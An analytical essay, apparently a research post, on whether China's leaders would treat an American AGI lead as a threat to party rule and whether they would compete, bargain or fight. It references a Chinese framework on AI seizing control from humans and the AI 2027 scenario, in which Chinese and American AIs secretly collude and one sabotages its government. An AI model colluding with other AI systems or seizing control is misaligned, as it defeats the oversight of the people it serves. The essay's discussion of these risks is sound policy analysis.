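There is firmer evidence that Chinese officials think about losing control of AI. The party's main policy document of July 2024 called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reads as a sign that a worry of China's leading scientists has reached top policy circles. In September 2024 a government standards committee published a framework that lists the risk of AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. The framework refers to humans in general, rather than the party. CNAS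 (2026), in a separate report from June, describes a party-state that "does not tolerate independent power centers", so one would expect it to hate the idea of a machine that gives orders. That is an inference from the party's character, and nobody has produced a document that confirms it.

Tegmark thinks the party would refuse to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants control above all else. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told CNBC that people made similar predictions about the internet and were wrong every time. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what it may do inside the country. The party has kept encouraging its laboratories, which so far supports her view, but it has not yet had a model that it could not control.

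Chinese scholars who meet foreign colleagues mostly talk about dangers that China and the United States share. In the spring of 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a discussion on Capitol Hill about risks that no country can manage alone, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. In March, scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy devoted a collection of papers to terrorists and criminals misusing AI. In London in April, Chinese and Western scientists jointly warned that groups with little technical skill might within a year be able to use some of the hacking methods that only states have now, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Such meetings attract the people most interested in common ground, and they would not be expected to raise the party's survival in front of Americans.

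### What Americans have written about the party's future

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to win clear military superiority and to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991". Americans see 1991 as the year the Cold War ended well, but the Chinese party sees it as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up.

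In the same essay, Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist whose movement helped bring down Slobodan Milošević, and dictators being unable to block it. A Chinese security official would very likely see this as a way to use software to start a colour revolution.

In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery quotes a later passage in which Amodei writes that today's autocracies need human enforcers, who sometimes refuse, and that "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits". They would therefore be very hard to reform or overthrow. Panickssery takes this as unusually direct evidence that some Americans want to win the race to keep the Chinese government vulnerable. The passage doesn't go that far, since a person can regret that a regime has become impossible to remove without proposing to remove it.

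Anthropic's paper of May 2026 asks the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI. The company writes that its quarrel is with the party, not the Chinese people, and that it hopes for peaceful relations. In Washington this distinction is a courtesy, but Xi rejected it when Mike Pompeo made it. A reader in Beijing might also notice that the paper counts political stability during the economic upheaval as one of four fronts on which the two sides compete.

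Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". He expected superintelligence to give a military advantage that could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Yet he wanted the United States, once it was certain to win, to offer Beijing a bargain that included a guarantee of non-interference in China's affairs, and he did not call for the party's removal.

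*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) presents the boldest version of this threat in a fictional month-by-month scenario with two endings. In the ending where the United States slows down to make its AI safe, the leading Chinese system strikes a secret deal with the American one. Around 2030 protests spread across China, the party's own AI sabotages the attempt to suppress them, and a bloodless coup backed by drones leads to elections. Panickssery adds that the other ending, in which the race continues, also assumes that a lead would make Americans interested in overthrowing the Chinese government.

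Stokes wants Washington to prepare for the possibility that China reaches AGI first. He proposes planning to steal the technology and running exercises on when and how to intervene. His options include military strikes on Chinese data centres, even before the AGI exists, though he tells planners to weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called such strikes "the height of recklessness". The proposal targets the technology rather than the party, but I doubt Chinese leaders would make that distinction when reading about an American attack on their territory to preserve an American lead.

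None of these writers makes American policy, but a Chinese analyst could reasonably study them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how people from research institutes brought their ideas about AGI and competition with China into the Biden administration. The administration imposed the first sweeping controls on chip exports a month before ChatGPT's release.

Other writers think the idea of a decisive lead is wrong. Stokes himself argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, and that this might not be feasible. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* points out that Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months, and argues that neither country is likely to keep a lead long enough to impose its values. Panickssery mostly objects to the opposite fear, that China would use AGI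 to overthrow Western governments, and finds no support for it in China's history.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the American argument closest to this question. They predict that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone. Delaney examines the grounds for that claim in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The argument is the same whether the state's survival or the government's is at stake, but the distinction would affect what an American government could offer to reassure Beijing.

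### The country, the party or both

With AGI, threats to the party are hard to separate from threats to the country, partly because of the doctrine and partly because the technical ways an American lead could hurt China would affect both.

Propaganda is the threat most clearly aimed at the party, but it is also where a lead in AGI would help the United States least. The party filters the internet at the border, requires users to register under their real names and can order a platform to delete anything the same day. Even a very persuasive foreign AI would have to get past the filters and keep its accounts from being shut down. The censors also have capable models of their own and control over the platforms where the propaganda would have to spread.

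The party could not keep a hacker out in the same way. Hackers could use an American model against China even if it was not sold there, and one unknown flaw may be enough to let them in. To find that flaw first, the defender needs a model about as good as the attacker's, so a real American lead would hurt China here. The networks at risk belong to power companies, missile units, the police and the censors. A Chinese official who learned that an American AGI could enter all of them would see a danger to both the country and the party, and if he was writing for Xi, he would put the party first.

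For these reasons, Beijing would probably first respond to an American AGI with alarm about hacking and the military balance, and that alarm would almost automatically extend to the party's safety. It would fear that Washington meant to remove the party only if the US lead lasted long enough to put China's ability to retaliate in doubt and American officials, rather than essayists, began talking about the end of party rule. Unrest at home would make that fear easier to provoke because, if Fravel is right about 1962, leaders dealing with unrest tend to believe that a rival has deliberately chosen that moment to act.

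Chinese leaders may already be far more frightened of American AGI than they let on. The party has suspected the United States of seeking its downfall since the 1950s and is unlikely to make an exception for so powerful a technology. But that suspicion is so constant that it is very little help in predicting what the party will do. It was there in 2023, when the party relaxed its rules, and in May 2026, when Xi and Trump discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. An internal Politburo text that named American AGI alongside peaceful evolution or colour revolution would be much better evidence that leaders see it as a threat to party rule, especially if the text dated from a quiet year.

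## If it did, would the party fight, bargain or compete?

If China's leaders decided that an American lead in AGI endangered the party, they would probably compete and bargain at the same time, which is roughly what they do now. Fighting would make sense to them only if waiting looked more dangerous than war and they could not trust any American promise. Both conditions are hard to meet, but leaders who feel insecure could come to believe they had been met.

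### A small model of the choice

The numbers here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities they represent. Suppose that China's leaders value their country's influence at 100 and their own hold on power at 300, and that an American lead in AGI threatens both. They can do nothing, go to war or make a concession.

If they do nothing, they lose 20 points of influence and risk losing power with probability *q*, so their expected loss is 20 + 300*q*.

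War brings a loss of 30 whatever the outcome. Victory and defeat are equally likely, and defeat adds a loss of 20, or 10 on average. The leaders' chance of losing power is 2 per cent after a victory and 30 per cent after a defeat, or 16 per cent on average. That risk is equivalent to a loss of 48 for them, which brings the total expected loss from war to 88.

A concession might be a limit on China's own AI or a retreat in some other quarrel. It costs 30, plus 300 times the chance of losing power that remains afterwards. That remaining chance depends on Washington. With an American assurance that Beijing believes, it falls to 5 per cent, and without one it stays at *q*. If *q* is 25 per cent, the losses are:

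| Choice | Cost apart from power | Chance of losing power | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 25% | 95 |
| War | 40 | 16% | 88 |
| Concession with a credible US assurance | 30 | 5% | 45 |
| Concession without one | 30 | 25% | 105 |

These leaders act only because they fear for the regime. If they cared only about influence, they would wait, because they would lose 20 by doing nothing, 30 by making a concession and 40 by going to war. Once waiting carries more than about a 23 per cent chance of losing power, war is better for them than waiting. But a concession is better than war as long as it leaves that chance below about 19 per cent. Washington would therefore only have to reduce the party's fear somewhat.

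The case for war is also fragile. If leaders lost power after half of all defeats instead of 30 per cent, the expected loss from war would be 118. If they allowed for a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange that destroyed everything they value, it would be about 104. In either case they would rather wait. Victory would also have to end the threat by stopping American AI, which is much harder than clearing a few mountain posts.

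The table does not include competition. Suppose a crash programme counts as a loss of 25 points and cuts the chance of losing power to 10 per cent. With the 20 points of lost influence and the remaining risk of losing power, the total loss is 75, which is better than war but worse than a bargain that Beijing trusts. Leaders who think they can catch up therefore have little reason to attack.

### What the party's history suggests

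On its land borders, the party made most of its concessions when trouble at home made a neighbour's help worth more than the land. If it behaved the same way over AI, unrest in China would make it more willing to bargain. But neighbours such as Nepal and Kazakhstan were weak, and China could see whether they let Chinese troops in or closed separatist newspapers. In a bargain over AGI, China would be the weaker side and would be relying on the other side's restraint, which it could not easily observe.

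The party used force when a rival was improving its position on land that China claimed and refused to negotiate on terms Beijing could accept. The equivalent in AI would be an American lead that widened every few months while Washington rejected any limits. Even then, the history does not suggest a quick attack. In 1962 Mao let Indian posts multiply for months and attacked only after an American assurance had eased his worries about Taiwan.

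Beijing has never offered to give up any part of its claim to Taiwan, so it is very unlikely to trade that claim for American restraint on AI. It would more likely ask Washington for concessions over Taiwan in return for its own cooperation.

The closest precedent for a frightening foreign lead in a technology is the atomic bomb. Mao decided to build one in January 1955, during the first Taiwan Strait crisis, when American officials were hinting at nuclear strikes. China was poor, insecure and far behind, but it chose to compete, keeping the programme going through the famine and testing a bomb in October 1964. That took almost a decade, though, and leaders who thought AGI was two years away might doubt they had time to do the same.

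If the party feared American AI mainly as a source of subversion, it would probably respond as it did to the internet, by tightening control at home. Force would be a more natural response to dangers that censorship cannot block, such as hacking or the loss of its nuclear deterrent.

### Why AI is harder to bargain over than a border

A lead in AGI cannot be divided the way land can in a border settlement, where each side keeps part and both can see afterwards whether the other has respected the line. Beijing and Washington could trade other things, such as chips, inspections, limits on training or promises about Taiwan, but a Chinese concession would not by itself shrink the American lead.

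An AI agreement is also harder to verify than a border agreement, where soldiers can count posts. Inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, but they would struggle to learn what a model can do or whether someone has copied it. Delaney thinks two rivals could keep developing superintelligence slowly only if each could check on the other, because otherwise both would be under pressure to break out first.

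Secrecy also makes it hard for Beijing to judge how worried to be. Delaney expects China to follow American projects fairly well, since the companies' security probably won't keep Chinese spies out. But knowing what a laboratory has built is much easier than predicting how that will affect the balance of power. He also observes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence, so American success could surprise them.

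India ordered its forward policy eleven months before China attacked, which left time for several offers of talks. AI could leave less time, because a small lead might grow large within months if AI systems took over most AI research. Delaney thinks the dangerous pace lies between a sudden leap, which would catch China unawares, and slow progress, which might never give the United States a decisive lead.

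Sarah Kreps argues instead, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that faster development could be stabilising, because the danger comes mostly from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another. Her point about ambiguity seems to apply strongly to the party, because leaders who already suspect a plot tend to assume the worst, as Mao did about India's aims in Tibet. It is less clear that they would judge better if AGI came quickly and left them no time to think.

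### What nuclear weapons change

China had no nuclear weapons in 1962. It now has hundreds, which makes an attack on the United States far riskier but also makes an American lead less frightening.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider what happens if AGI does not let a country disable its rivals' nuclear weapons. They think a United States that lost the AGI race could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. By the same reasoning, if China came second, it might lose disputes in the South China Sea or over Taiwan, because nuclear threats are hard to believe when the stakes are limited. But nobody could safely invade it.

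Sam Winter-Levy, who has written about AI and nuclear deterrence, makes a similar point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He says the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over issues Moscow cares about enough to risk a nuclear crisis.

This should reassure a Chinese leader who fears conquest but won't reassure one who fears a colour revolution. However, a leader who fears a colour revolution also has less to gain from a war.

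If AGI seemed able to find and disable nuclear weapons, Goldstein and Salib expect governments to take dangerous precautions. They might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. The party would probably find it hard to spread launch authority, because Xi has worked hard to concentrate military decisions in his own hands. An automatic system would keep that authority away from the generals, but the party would have to trust a machine with it.

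### Sabotage as a substitute for war

A government that feared a rival's AI could try to damage the project instead of going to war or waiting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by hacking or other covert means and in the extreme by bombing data centres.

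The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* does not depend on the leading state's intentions. If that state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its rivals would be at its mercy. The paper distinguishes between an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, and a "strategic monopoly" that removes it. It argues that sabotage is easy enough that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the present situation. To keep that situation stable, the paper recommends that governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

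Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Washington did not attack, and China got the bomb. Chinese leaders could conclude from this that strong countries think about preventive strikes, or that they usually decide against them.

Delaney, whose essay assumes that the US is ahead, breaks the theory into three claims and puts a probability on each:

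- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence (about 70 per cent)
- if so, China sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent)
- if so, the US backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60 per cent)

Multiplying the estimates together gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage and threats keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. Multiplying only the first two gives a 42 per cent chance of Chinese sabotage on that scale. These are one researcher's judgements. Hacking that delayed a laboratory by a few weeks would not count, so he presumably thinks some lesser sabotage is more likely.

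Delaney uses "near-total loss of power" to mean either the party's removal or the end of China as a great power. The distinction may not matter much for predicting an attack, since leaders would dread both, but it matters a great deal for preventing one, because a promise to leave the party alone addresses only the first.

He lists forms of sabotage from least to most severe. Hacking comes first, followed by deniable damage such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Then come frequent assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes, and finally nuclear attacks on data centres or a high-altitude nuclear explosion to destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. China has made some preparations for hacking. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had placed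 itself inside the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

One objection to MAIM is that AI progress has no obvious line to defend. An American company could add computing power gradually, and no single addition would justify an attack. But building its posts one at a time did not protect India in 1962. Mao answered with small countermoves and then a large one. Delaney similarly expects a government to signal its limits by starting with minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

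*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow AI down but not stop it permanently. If companies learned to protect their projects against hacking, governments could only threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The paper does credit mutual deterrence with slowing both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines the analogy with nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises MAIM and recommends restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues that the United States should prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks, whoever is ahead.

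Game theory does not settle the question, because the answer depends on the options the players have. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a game in which each side has reason to speed up until both find a way to coordinate. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives the United States and China more options, and in its models they mostly end up sabotaging each other.

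### When a preventive attack is most likely

Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the beliefs that would push a government towards attacking. According to a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (quoted in the newsletter Import AI), a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

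Few Chinese officials talk this way in public. They mostly describe AI as a long contest that the country with the widest adoption will win. If the government believes this, it has no reason to risk a nuclear war over one American breakthrough. The January 2025 army essay on an "AGI surprise strike" is an exception, but nobody has shown that Xi shares its view.

Beliefs can change, and American behaviour could help change them. Import AI describes a dilemma in which telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could also make a preventive attack more likely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Trump administration now officially says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that the White House said Xi had agreed to the term.

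RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* reprints an abstract in which researchers say uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. China's leaders have tended to be cautious when a threat was vague and foreign, as after 1989, and to use force when soldiers were visibly advancing. An American data centre in Texas looks more like the first kind of threat.

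The taboo on attacking data centres has weakened a little. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But those countries are small and have no nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war. Delaney similarly argues that Chinese attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

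### Could Washington give an assurance that Beijing believed?

Everything in the model depends on whether a promise can lower the party's fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they see two main obstacles.

Rivals might doubt a pledge from Washington for two reasons. The first is that a pledge that binds Washington today, because breaking it would damage trade or alliances, might bind it very little once AI had made it far more powerful than everyone else. An aggressive government could make the same pledge as a peaceful one, wait for that lead and then break it. The second is that governments change. Rivals may trust today's president and still worry about the next one, or about how great power will change the present one.

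When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. His assurance is an example of the second problem because his term ends in January 2029.

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. They are more hopeful about measures that would make it difficult to attack a rival's sovereignty. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave, or the government could restrict who may use the most dangerous systems. Delaney discusses a stronger version, in which American AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government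 and would block anyone from building an AI without that rule. He expects Washington to be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint.

The assurance would not need to be perfect. Chinese leaders cannot be sure that a decisive lead is possible, that America will get one, or that it would use one against them. Patell and Guest argue that, given these doubts, a modest gain in confidence could prevent a war, and might need to last only until China caught up. In the small model too, lowering the chance of losing power from 25 to 18 per cent is enough to make a concession better than fighting.

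They mostly write about a country's survival, but the party needs a promise about its own rule, which is more awkward to give. Washington can easily say that it won't invade China. An American politician would find it harder to say that he accepts the party's rule, and harder still to bind the companies, foundations and broadcasters that the party also blames for unrest. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as part of American state power, so a promise that covered only the government might not reassure Beijing much.

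RAND's *Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) came close to proposing the necessary promise. In October 2025 RAND announced the report's recommendations, among them that the United States should reject "absolute versions of victory" and accept the party's legitimacy. RAND has since taken the report down, and its website lists it only as under further review. Washington has not adopted the proposal as policy. Joe Biden did tell Xi in 2022 that the United States did not seek to change China's system, but a later president can drop a verbal assurance without any formal step.

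### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs for training AI. A war over the island could therefore set back American AI much more than hacking a laboratory would. American export controls already keep the best of these chips from Chinese customers, so China would lose less from a stoppage than it would have a decade ago.

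In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a government-linked think tank in Beijing, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. China would probably not gain working factories. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that year that an invasion would stop the plants from operating, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could disable those machines remotely.

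Stopping the plants would be easier than capturing them, since a blockade might be enough. But the United States would keep running the chips it already had, so if AGI were a year away, cutting off new ones might come too late to prevent it. If AGI were ten years away, TSMC's factories in Arizona and its competitors in South Korea would have time to replace much of the supply. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own advanced chips for this reason. A blockade would help China most if AGI were a few years off, and its leaders would have to be confident of that estimate before risking the party's future on it.

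AGI could more plausibly lead to a war over Taiwan by changing the military balance. If American AI made the island much easier to defend, China's claim would weaken in the way that has led it to use force before, and its leaders might attack before the new weapons arrived. This would be a preventive war, with the chips as an extra reason for it or an extra loss from it. China's leaders could start it without thinking that AGI threatened the party directly, though the party's legitimacy would still be at stake because of what it has told the public about unification.

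This danger also exists with more ordinary military AI, and China is buying the same kinds of weapons. For now, its leaders can reasonably expect the balance around Taiwan to keep shifting in their favour, which gives them a reason to wait.

### What Beijing is doing now

China has mainly responded by competing. In May 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI. It has also used its buying power to push its companies towards Chinese chips. In 2025 regulators discouraged them from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

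China has since ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American licences allow it to buy, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is building its own supply and is probably many years behind. Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as a success, but if he is right, the small number of orders suggests that China's leaders expect a long contest. A government that expected AGI within two years and feared that it would end party rule should want every good chip it could get, rather than give them up to be independent later.

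The evidence is mixed. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese firms were renting computing power in overseas data centres. Some Chinese companies evidently still want American chips, whatever their government prefers.

Beijing has also answered American export controls with its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in late 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. It extended the licence requirement to several rare earths in April 2025 and announced much wider controls that October. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

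That exchange is the closest thing so far to a bargain over technology. China gained something by threatening economic harm, and neither side had to trust the other for long. A temporary suspension is also easy to verify and reverse, unlike a promise about superintelligence.

China again threatened countermeasures after the rule of 16 November, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. In the Chinese account, he said the two countries should prevent escalation and manage differences they could not yet resolve.

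### The US–China dialogue on AI

American and Chinese officials held a single meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The current talks began with the Beijing summit in May 2026. In September the two countries' economic teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI, according to Xinhua's report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

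After the two leaders met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

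The main result of the Shenzhen summit was an understanding that AI should never launch a major military action without a human decision. Bessent announced it on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. In Xinhua's vaguer account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

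This is useful, since a war that a machine started by mistake would be a disaster for both governments. But it does little to ease the fear that matters in the model, because Washington has not promised to limit its lead or to refrain from using it against the party. At the Shenzhen summit Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi had said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

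Both sides seem to treat AI largely as part of their economic relationship. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade, set up the dialogue. Essays from Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing university's security centre, have called for putting AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings on the grounds that the worst risks cross borders. Neither approach has much to do with the party's survival, though Chinese officials would be unlikely to raise that with Americans.

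The party may instead be seeking assurance through an agreement with Washington. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". If Tong Zhao is right, Chinese leaders use that phrase to mean a relationship in which Washington accepts the legitimacy of China's political system. Americans could sign such a plan without intending to accept that legitimacy.

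Beijing also tends to suspend talks when it is angry. It cut off several military channels after Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei in 2022, and in July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and the dispute over chips is still open. If the party suspends the AI channel too, the two governments could be without it in the kind of crisis they created it for.
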